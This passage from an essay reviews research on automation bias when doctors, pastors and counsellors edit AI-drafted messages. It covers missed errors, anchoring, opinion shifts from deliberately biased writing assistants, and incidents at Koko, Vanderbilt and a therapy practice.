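*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on using AI to check clinical notes, interprets the experiment as showing that doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, at a quarter to a third of each. This counts against the view that omissions are the hardest errors to catch, but the evidence is weak either way because the whole experiment included only four errors. Medical training also prepares doctors to spot the omissions that were tested, since every doctor learns the signs of a blood clot. Pastors have no comparable training in noticing that a condolence letter leaves out the dead man's first wife.

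### Wrong advice in controlled trials

Researchers have also compared doctors offered deliberately wrong AI advice with doctors offered good advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

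The doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so if the bad advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points, which is a lot for people who had just spent 20 hours learning to distrust this kind of output. This trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how bad advice compares with no advice, only how much worse it is than good advice. A newer model does not remove the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors were given ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with planted errors, and those who also saw a warning signal scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

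Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, supplied the missing comparison by having every doctor answer alone first. They asked 46 doctors from 21 countries 16 dermatology questions each. Each doctor then saw an AI assistant's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

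With the assistant's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, about two thirds. These doctors did much better than those in the portal experiment, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer before they saw the assistant's. Someone who reviews a draft usually hasn't written an answer of their own first.

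The doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the assistant's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw a convincing source, so the sources may not have caused the difference. Doctors who were already wavering may have read them more generously. Still, a pastor should probably be wary when a draft cites chapter and verse for a claim about what the Bible promises the bereaved, because the reference may be real and still not support the claim.

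Reviewers also reject good advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where the doctor was wrong and the assistant right, the doctor did not adopt the right answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. So a human and a machine together don't reliably do better than the machine alone. A reviewer of messages would make a similar mistake by deleting the one sentence that tells a patient to go to hospital, thinking it sounds alarmist.

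These experiments test diagnosis, where researchers can score answers against a correct one, and the doctors had only written cases to go on. A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether specialists who received help from a chatbot before a consultation had adopted its assessments. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot did little better than chance, which the paper calls compelling evidence against direct adoption of AI text.

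This result is good evidence that the specialists were not copying the chatbot's reports. It is weaker evidence about whether they caught errors, because the researchers compared whole groups of notes and did not plant mistakes in the reports. The specialists also had the patient in the room, whose answers could contradict the chatbot. A counsellor reading an email at her desk has only the text, so her situation is closer to that of the doctors in the experiments.

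### What people say they check

A survey at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, suggests that much AI text is not fully checked. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reports answers that 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists gave between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly letters and discharge summaries. These users estimated that they checked 70% of its output line by line before putting it into the record. Thirty-six of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient if left uncorrected.

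Doctors may have skimmed the other 30% of documents, or checked only the doses, before adding them to the record. But the figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how carefully doctors checked.

Users who trusted the tools more also checked a smaller share of the output, though the relationship was modest (a correlation of −0.31). The survey can't show which came first. Trust may lead people to check less, and people who check less will find fewer errors that might reduce their trust. The 20 users who had never found a serious error may have been lucky, or they may have missed errors because they weren't checking for them.

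### Why reviewers do better with dictation

Human review works much better in at least one related task, correcting the text that speech-recognition software produces from doctors' dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of research on such software by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers fixed about seven in eight of the faulty ones, compared with about one in three for the doctors in the portal experiment.

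The comparison is rough because Biro and colleagues chose four serious errors, while the dictation figures cover whatever errors the software made. But the gap is wide enough to need an explanation, and several differences between the tasks could contribute to it.

A reviewer can check dictated text against the recording or their own memory of what they said, but a reply to a patient has no original to check it against.

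Transcription errors also tend to stand out. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test with orthodontic records in which one system transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would notice that. The reply about the child's stomach bug, however, presumably read well throughout, because it would have been a good answer about a different illness.

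Another factor is how often errors occur. Someone who finds a significant mistake in nearly two out of three notes soon expects one in the next. A person correcting a transcript also knows that their task is to find mistakes, whereas a doctor reviewing drafts is mainly trying to answer patients and clear the inbox.

Other studies of AI text fit this account. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one invented detail, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that clinicians often revise names, doses and details of tests in notes that AI drafts from recorded consultations. Reviewers seem fairly good at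 catching concrete statements that they can compare with a record, though the splint is only one case and a count of corrections leaves out the errors that nobody corrected.

For a pastor, this group includes the name of the person who died and the date and place of the funeral, but not Ruth's doubts about a reunion or the missing reply to her last sentence.

### Why careful people miss errors

#### Reliable performance

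Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Because attention is limited, someone with several tasks shifts it from those that seem to be running well to those that don't. A doctor with a reliable drafting tool and a waiting room full of patients will therefore focus on the patients rather than the drafts.

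It is reasonable for people to rely more on a tool that fails less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents.

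Biro and colleagues suspect that complacency set in during their experiment, where 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. Misplaced trust can have a large effect, as a study of mammograms shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

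| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The study had no group whose first ten suggestions were unreliable, so it can't separate the effect of reliable early suggestions from that of the suggestion itself. It also did not test text. Thirty years of writing to the bereaved probably help a senior priest catch errors, but he should not assume they protect him from missing them.

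#### Letting the machine decide where to look

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka and colleagues, 1999) reports the classic experiment on omission and commission errors. Students did a simulated flight task, some with only the instruments and some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid as well. Students with the aid made more omission errors, missing events it failed to flag. They also made commission errors, following its wrong instructions when the instruments, which were always accurate, showed something else.

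The students without the aid noticed more events because they had to keep watching the dials, while the others waited for a prompt. A draft can have the same effect on a person answering a letter. The reviewer checks how well the draft responds to the points it covers, but doesn't consider the points in the letter that it leaves out.

Goddard and colleagues (2012) later reviewed research on automated decision support, mainly in medicine, and documented the same over-reliance. But some over-reliance has little to do with machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, all the advice came from people, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made readers significantly less accurate whichever label it had. A bishop who signs letters that his chaplain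 drafts has presumably always been open to the same mistake, although the chaplain at least knows the diocese.

#### Rare errors

People also get worse at finding things that are rarely there, even when no machine is advising them, because they become quicker to decide that there is nothing to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

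The exact figures won't carry over from searching pictures to reading letters, but reviewers of letters probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The portal experiment may therefore understate how often doctors miss errors, because more than a fifth of its drafts contained one. In a clinic where only one draft in thirty did, the doctors might have missed more than two thirds of the errors.

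#### Time pressure

Time pressure may not make reviewers approve more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and then with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. In 560 assessments with AI, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. That rate was the same under time pressure, but when the experts followed bad advice, their estimates were less accurate if they were hurried. The researchers had to discard so much data that they could only describe these patterns, not test them statistically.

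A countdown in an experiment also differs from the pressure of a long working day. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that supervised drafting assumes expert reviewers will catch every critical error, even though they do worse under real workflow pressure. Biro and colleagues suggest that pressure also affects doctors before they see a first draft, because they may be so overextended that they eagerly adopt anything that promises relief.

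#### Fluent prose

Sarah Preum says in Dartmouth's account of its study that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Someone who can explain a rare disease clearly has usually studied it, so fluency is a reasonable sign of knowledge in human writers. A language model, however, writes just as clearly when it is wrong.

This cause has the least direct evidence of those discussed here. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but says that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Biro and colleagues could not test it either, because they had no clumsy drafts to compare with the smooth ones. The nearest evidence concerns reasons and sources shown beside an answer. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.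 In the dermatology study, doctors mostly deferred to wrong answers that seemed to have a source.

### How many faulty messages get through?

The number of harmful messages that reach people depends on three things:

**harmful messages sent = drafts used × error rate × miss rate**

The error rate is the share of drafts with a harmful error, and the miss rate is the share of those drafts that the reviewer fails to correct. If a doctor uses 200 drafts and the error rate is 3%, six drafts contain a harmful error. If she misses two thirds of them, as the doctors in the experiment did on average, four remain uncorrected.

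The 3% error rate is an assumption, and real rates vary with the model and with what counts as an error. The AI checker that Chen and colleagues tested found a much higher rate in the drafts clinicians used, but it counted errors of every kind. Only drafts that someone used should count, because a discarded draft harms nobody.

For a pastor who used five drafts a week, the same rates would mean about five faulty letters a year. No published experiment seems to have measured either rate for clergy. If the figure is roughly right, the pastor would have little chance of learning from experience, since five letters in 260 are easy to overlook and few mourners write back to complain.

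A better model changes the sum in two ways. It makes fewer errors, and its good record may lead the reviewer to check less.

| | Faulty drafts in 200 | Share the reviewer misses | Faulty messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 6 | Two thirds | 4 |
| Better model, same care | 2 | Two thirds | 1.3 |
| Better model, less care | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Better model, no checking at all | 2 | 100% | 2 |

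Even in the last row, patients receive half as many faulty messages as before. Reviewers already miss two thirds of faulty drafts, so their miss rate can rise by at most half, to 100%. Any model that cuts the number of faulty drafts by more than a third will therefore lower the number that reach patients, even if reviewers stop reading the drafts. This suggests that at these rates a hospital could gain more from better software than it would lose from its doctors paying less attention.

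The result holds only if nothing else changes. A doctor who trusts the better model may use it for more messages. If she goes from 200 drafts to 500 and misses 90% of the errors, 4.5 faulty messages get through, more than before. The remaining errors may also be more serious, and the formula counts a wrong clinic address the same as a missed blood clot unless someone weights errors by severity.

Errors are also likely to become harder to catch as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* argues that progress in AI may reduce obvious errors while producing others that are less recognisable. Suppose that three of the doctor's six faulty drafts contain glaring mistakes, of which she misses one, and three contain subtle mistakes, all of which she misses. Four faulty drafts get through. If a new model stops making the glaring mistakes, only the three drafts with subtle mistakes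 are still faulty, and she misses them all. Her patients are better off, but her miss rate has risen from two thirds to 100%, and a manager who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that she had become less careful.

### The sender's own mistakes

Four faulty messages in 200, or 2%, is alarming only if the doctor would have sent fewer without the drafts. If she makes a harmful mistake in 1% of the replies she writes herself, she would have sent two, so the drafts doubled the number. She would have sent six if her rate were 3%, and the drafts would have helped. Biro and colleagues can't tell whether the drafts increased or reduced their doctors' errors.

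A trial in lung pathology shows how much this comparison can matter. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 assisted cases, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the diagnosis had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had gone from right to wrong. The portal experiment's method would count all 93 as misses, giving a miss rate of 77.5%, which looks like severe automation bias. Over the whole trial, 477 diagnoses were wrong without the AI and right with it, while accuracy fell in 32.

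Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. Some of the doctors who let the outdated vaccination guidance through may have been out of date themselves and would have written the same thing. That explanation seems less likely for the sick child. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to ask herself what is wrong with him before she can write anything, but a doctor reviewing the draft was given an answer before she had asked.

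Clinicians leave things out as well. In the emergency department study, researchers found six omissions in the AI drafts, then checked the notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items were not very important. They may be right, but busy doctors also leave out things that matter, such as questions about symptoms, which clinicians in the Dartmouth study rarely asked in their real replies. O'Kane and colleagues report that when researchers compared AI notes directly with clinicians' notes, the AI omitted less and invented more than the clinicians did.

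AI advice does not always make experts more accurate, and whether it helps on balance depends on how often it is right. When judging the tumour cells, the experts replaced 38 correct judgements with the AI's wrong ones and corrected 29 of their own errors, so on that count they would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals as finding that wrong AI recommendations made them less accurate than they were unaided, while correct ones made them much more accurate.

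For personal messages, the two methods also produce different kinds of mistakes, which a count of errors would not show. If Claire had written to Ruth herself that night, she might have forgotten the hospice bed, or put off replying until Thursday, which could have been too late. But she would not have remembered Danny at a church supper he never attended, and to answer Ruth's message she would have had to read it line by line, including the last line, which was the one that mattered. Nobody seems to have measured how often pastors or counsellors make serious mistakes in letters they write alone, so it is still unknown whether drafts would lead them to make more or fewer.

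## Does a draft change what the sender says when it contains no error?

An error-free draft can still change what the sender says, because the sender starts from the model's choice of topics, order and tone. Anchoring is the influence of a first version on later judgement, and editing is especially prone to it because the first version stays on the screen throughout.

Suppose a pastor uses a model to draft a letter to a woman whose brother stopped returning her calls after their father's funeral. The model writes four accurate paragraphs: condolences, a remark that sleep often suffers after a death, an invitation to the church's grief group, and a hope that her brother will get in touch. The pastor puts in her father's name, cuts a stiff phrase and adds a memory of the service. Without the draft, he would have begun with the brother, because he knows that the brother's silence hurts her most.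 His edits improve the letter but keep the model's order, so the brother still comes last.

### Six oncologists, with and without drafts

The first direct evidence that this happens to clinicians came from a Boston study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). Six radiation oncologists answered messages from invented cancer patients, first as they normally would and then by editing GPT-4 drafts until these were acceptable to send. GPT-4 had also written the 100 cases, which an oncologist edited to make them realistic. Each doctor handled 26 cases, and more than half of the cases went to two doctors.

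Mass General Brigham, the health system that ran the study, reports that the doctors found 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing. About 7% were unsafe to send unedited, usually because they misstated how urgent the problem was.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other doctors developed ten categories for the content of the replies, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. The mix of content in the edited drafts did not differ significantly from the mix in the unedited drafts, but it differed clearly from the mix in the doctors' own replies. The unedited drafts included more education and advice on what to do if things got worse than the doctors' own replies did. They less often included instructions to come in or a description of what the doctor would do next.

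The doctors also agreed more on the content of their replies when they edited the model's drafts than when they wrote unaided. Agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment, although they were supposed to use the model to phrase their own. But the drafts may also have reminded all of them of the same good practice, which would raise the score too.

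Some of the change must come from length alone, since a 34-word reply has little room to educate the patient. The doctors also had to edit the draft, whereas clinicians in most hospital pilots ignored most of the drafts. But the doctors had already answered the messages once without help, which should have made them harder to sway.

### What later studies of doctors found

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) ran a newer, more even comparison in *Editing with AI*. They had nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. The doctors who could edit the drafts themselves changed only 34 of the 144, and they deleted material far more often than they added it.

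One surgeon left in a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, although he tells his own patients to wait two. He noticed the difference but let it stand, explaining that the draft was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon in the study worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

Figures from working hospitals are harder to interpret. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that clinicians in Groningen who built on a draft typically used 86% of its words in the message they sent. But they had chosen those drafts over a blank reply, presumably because many already matched what they wanted to say, so the figure doesn't show how much the drafts influenced them.

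Better drafts could have more influence on what the sender says. In the *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, six clinicians rated the effort of editing on a four-point scale. Drafts from the hospital's records software averaged 2.38, while those from two systems using more recent models averaged about 1.4. Hospitals want less editing, but it also means that more of the draft reaches the patient unchanged.

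### Experiments on writing with suggestions

Researchers outside medicine have tested the same influence on far more people and measured whether it changes the writer's own opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

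People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

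Haste explains part of this. The assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds about twice as far as the posts of people who took four to six minutes. But it still moved the slower group's posts, and people wrote 63% of their sentences without help, so most weren't simply accepting whatever it suggested.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues looked for the mechanism by showing 19 people replays of their own writing sessions with a similar assistant. The writers said they had started by asking what they thought about social media, but once a suggestion appeared, they asked whether they agreed with it. Many accepted text they would not have written themselves, since nothing in it was wrong. They then put it into their own words and added examples from their lives, which made it feel like theirs. One described the result as "the same ideas,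 but just written differently."

Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two people who disliked the assistant's suggestions argued against them, so their posts were about topics the assistant had introduced. Similarly, a pastor who deletes a draft's cheerful last paragraph could end up writing a more careful paragraph about hope, when he had meant to write about the brother.

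Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they covered it were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis counted only the words writers typed themselves. Some of this link probably exists because the assistant was continuing whatever the writer had begun. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and both assisted groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

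The shift in opinion recurred in later experiments. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two, with 2,582 people in total, in which both the writing and the later survey answers moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News). Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). Some of the researchers also worked on the original study, so an independent replication would be useful.

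These assistants differ from an ordinary drafting tool because the researchers biased them on purpose and because they offered text a little at a time while the person typed. The deliberate bias probably makes the experiments overstate how much an ordinary draft affects people's opinions. Still, someone writes the instructions for every drafting tool, and the Groningen clinicians could not see the instructions for theirs. Offering text in small pieces may make the experiments understate the effect, since *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

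### Writers who approve a change they did not want

In an experiment for *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about their opinions on political questions. An ordinary AI model, not set up to favour a side, then wrote its own version of each paragraph based on the person's views, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. People changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

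More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. With AI, the same writers came across as more confident, more optimistic, somewhat friendlier, less angry and more politically extreme. Readers' impressions of different writers also became more alike, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. The writers had said they would not want AI to alter how their opinions or emotions came across, yet they approved paragraphs in which it had. Warning a separate group about these effects made no reliable difference to how often they edited.

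These writers had already put their views into their own words before they saw the AI's version, so uncertainty about their own opinions can't be the whole explanation. The distortion was smaller when the model had more to work from. It averaged 10.5 points on a 100-point scale when the model was given only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion, and 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. A pastor who types "condolence letter, father died" gives the model about as little information as the numerical rating did.

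### What happens to a particular faith, dialect or relationship?

AI suggestions can also make people from different cultures write more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write three short essays and an email in English. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o. The Indians' and Americans' essays were more similar with AI, and the Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. Grammar corrections did not explain the increased similarity.

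Of these tasks, the email is the closest to a personal message. Participants asked their boss for two weeks' leave and explained why. When they wrote without AI, a simple classifier correctly identified the writer as Indian or American 83% of the time. With AI, its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above chance.

In an essay about Diwali, one Indian participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, described sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second essay is false, but it leaves out nearly all of the festival's religious content. The researchers chose these two essays to illustrate a pattern, so the examples do not show how common that pattern was.

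No experiment seems to have tested this on pastoral letters, so what follows is inference. A Catholic priest might write that he will offer Mass for the dead man on Thursday, and a Pentecostal pastor might call the funeral a homegoing. AI drafts for both could easily offer comfort in treasured memories instead. Each would find that line acceptable and might leave it in. If both did, parishioners of two churches with different beliefs about death would receive much the same letter.

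A draft seems at least as likely to change the sender's dialect and usual way of talking to the recipient. Claire's messages to Ruth tease her about her driving, and a model that has never seen them would probably leave the teasing out. If AI makes writers sound more optimistic and less angry, a counsellor's reply to a client who is furious with her sister may be more soothing than the counsellor intended, and the client may read it as a request to calm down.

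A sender can reduce the problem by giving the model more context. GPT-4o's suggestions became more Indian after the writer mentioned something Indian, so a Catholic priest who tells the model his tradition should get a more Catholic letter. A ten-year friendship is harder to describe in a prompt, and churches' privacy rules may forbid sharing the details.

### When the draft improves the message

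A draft's influence on the sender can be good for the recipient. In the cataract study, other doctors who didn't know how each answer had been produced rated the AI-assisted ones as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts. One surgeon said that when writing from scratch she kept asking herself, "Am I forgetting something?" Her worry was reasonable, because the answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long as the edited ones.

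Drafting with AI may also make replies warmer. In their review, Hu and colleagues describe a study of 13 retina specialists in which answers the experts produced with AI scored best for overall quality and second for empathy, behind one chatbot's answers. But in a dermatology study in the same review, doctors' own replies seemed more empathetic than the model's. In a third study there, on 50 messages from unhappy patients, the researchers thought drafts could be useful starting points but could also escalate an emotional exchange.

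An oncologist who averages 34 words per reply probably feels sympathy for her patients that she is too tired to type at the end of a long day. If the draft includes a sentence of sympathy and she keeps it because it is true, the patient reads sympathy that she feels but would have left out. Defenders of AI drafts could fairly say that, in this case, the message she would have written unaided is the distorted one.

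### How can anyone tell help from lost judgement?

Asking senders whether they are happy with a message does not settle whether the draft changed what they say. When the writers in Röttger's study preferred the AI paragraph, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own words. Some may have been right, since not everyone writes well, but the same people approved changes they had said they would object to.

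A better test is whether the sender would have approved a different draft just as readily. Suppose the cataract draft had told patients to wait three weeks before washing their hair. If the surgeon would have left that in too, the number came from the draft and his approval added nothing. If he would have changed it to two weeks, he was at least limiting what he would accept. Researchers could test this by giving similar doctors different drafts, all medically acceptable, and checking how closely their replies follow them. Jakesch and colleagues did roughly this with opinions, and found that participants' opinions shifted toward those the assistant favoured.

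For a single message, the sender can ask why they are keeping each part and whether the reason concerns the recipient. Claire's draft mentioned the hospice bed, which she might otherwise have forgotten. She would keep it because Ruth had asked about it, so the draft helped her do what she already wanted to. If she had kept "beloved brother" because it sounded nice, her reason would have had nothing to do with Ruth.

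Whether the replies should agree also matters. Six oncologists who get the same message about chest pain should all tell the patient to come in, so a draft that makes their replies more alike probably helps. Surgeons at one hospital should perhaps give the same advice about hair-washing, and one surgeon in the study thought a hospital would want that. Six pastors have no similar reason to console a widow in the same way, since each knows her differently or not at all.

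### Does the skill of writing such messages fade?

No study seems to have tested whether pastors, counsellors or doctors get worse at writing personal messages after using AI drafts, though Pope Leo's warning that an unused brain weakens is plausible for letters. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of writing, cited by Bhat and colleagues. Kosmyna and colleagues found weaker connectivity between brain regions and less mental engagement in people writing with a language model than in people writing without one. Umarova and colleagues found that some ways of using an AI assistant hinder the writer's own ideas.

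Both are only distantly related to the question. They concern what happens while someone is using the tool, and a person can think less hard during a task without becoming less able to do it later. The pilots of Air France 447 may have actually lost skill, but flying by hand depends on practised reactions in a way that writing a condolence letter does not.

Writing to someone in trouble takes at least two abilities, finding words and working out what the person needs to hear, and they may weaken at different rates. The cataract surgeons touched on the second when they said that writing from scratch took more recall. A pastor who uses drafts but still visits people will keep practising that ability at the bedside, while a counsellor who answers mostly by message may have fewer other chances to practise it.

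To find out whether using drafts weakens professionals' own writing, researchers would need to have them write some replies without help before they start using drafts and again a year later, and compare them with colleagues who never used drafts. The study would also need to include beginners. An experienced priest who has written hundreds of letters to the bereaved could show a measurable decline, but a curate who has used drafts since her first week might show none because she never learned to write the letters herself.

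## Does human review make an AI-drafted message acceptable to the person who receives it?

A recipient sees only the finished message, so she cannot tell whether, or how carefully, someone reviewed an AI draft. Her opinion of the review matters only if she learns that AI was involved. Recipients did learn this in three widely reported incidents, at a peer-support service, at a university and among therapists' clients. These incidents probably make AI drafts seem more upsetting than they usually are, since nobody reports the drafts that go unnoticed.

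### Koko's peer supporters

Koko is a mental health service whose users support one another. For a few days in October 2022, it let helpers generate replies with GPT-3, which they could edit, send or reject, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Helpers sent about 30,000 AI-assisted messages to some 4,000 people. Co-founder Rob Morris announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling and Then Realizes* (2023) quotes his claims that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that helpers took half as long to respond. He also said the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine".

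Many readers took "people" to mean Koko's users, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reported it that way. Morris told Gizmodo that he had meant himself and his team, who found the messages formulaic. He said users had known all along because each message had a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

If Morris's later account is right, recipients who had been told about the AI still preferred its messages, which is almost the opposite of the popular version. But he also said that users could choose whether to read the note about the AI, so some may have missed it. He told Vice that he had no plan to publish the study. Without a paper, outsiders can't check how much higher the ratings were or how many recipients noticed the note.

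Critics also disputed whether users had properly consented. Morris said that everyone consents when they use the service, and that a university would have classed the experiment as exempt. Luke Stark, who teaches information and media studies at Western University in Canada, told Vice that no ethics board seemed to have reviewed the experiment and that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always cause concern.

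A person at Koko controlled every message and could reject the AI's draft. But the reviewers were other users with no training, and Koko asked people who had just sought help to answer others while they waited. Morris put the typical response time at well under a minute, which left helpers little time to read the post, read the draft and change it. He could often recognise messages that helpers had left largely unedited. Koko is therefore better evidence about quick approval than about careful review.

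The evidence that AI help can improve such messages is firmer. Scientific American describes a study by Tim Althoff and colleagues in which peer supporters wrote with help from a chatbot designed for empathy. Recipients rated these messages 20% more empathetic than messages people wrote alone. Nearly half preferred the AI-assisted messages, while the rest preferred those written alone or had no preference.

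### Vanderbilt's email after a shooting

In February 2023, days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed its own students about caring for one another. A line at the end of the email credited ChatGPT. Students objected, and the office apologised.

The credit line called the email a paraphrase, so staff had presumably reworked the model's text instead of pasting it in. They had also disclosed that they used it, so the students can't have been objecting to concealment. The students resented the office's use of a chatbot for this message at all, and checking the wording more carefully would not have resolved that objection. Before opening ChatGPT, someone needed to ask whether the occasion called for staff to write the email themselves.

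### Condolences for a dog

In a 2025 report for MIT Technology Review, Laurie Clarke collected several cases of therapists using AI. Al-Sibai retells them in *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*. In one case, Hope, a 25-year-old American, messaged her therapist after her dog died. The reply included a line about how hard it must be "not having him by your side right now". The therapist had left a line at the top describing the text as "more human, heartfelt". Al-Sibai calls this line a prompt, but it reads more like the chatbot's introduction to its draft.

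The word "more" suggests that the therapist had found an earlier version too cold and asked for another. If so, she had reviewed the tone, with some success, since the condolences seemed heartfelt. But she can't have read the message from the beginning before sending it. When Hope asked, the therapist admitted using AI and explained that she had never had a dog. Hope, who had gone into therapy because of problems with trust, felt "kind of betrayed".

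Hope objected to her therapist turning to a chatbot to console her. A proper check would have removed the stray line, and she would never have known, but her therapist would still have used the chatbot. For a recipient like Hope, better review can make the AI harder to detect without resolving the objection.

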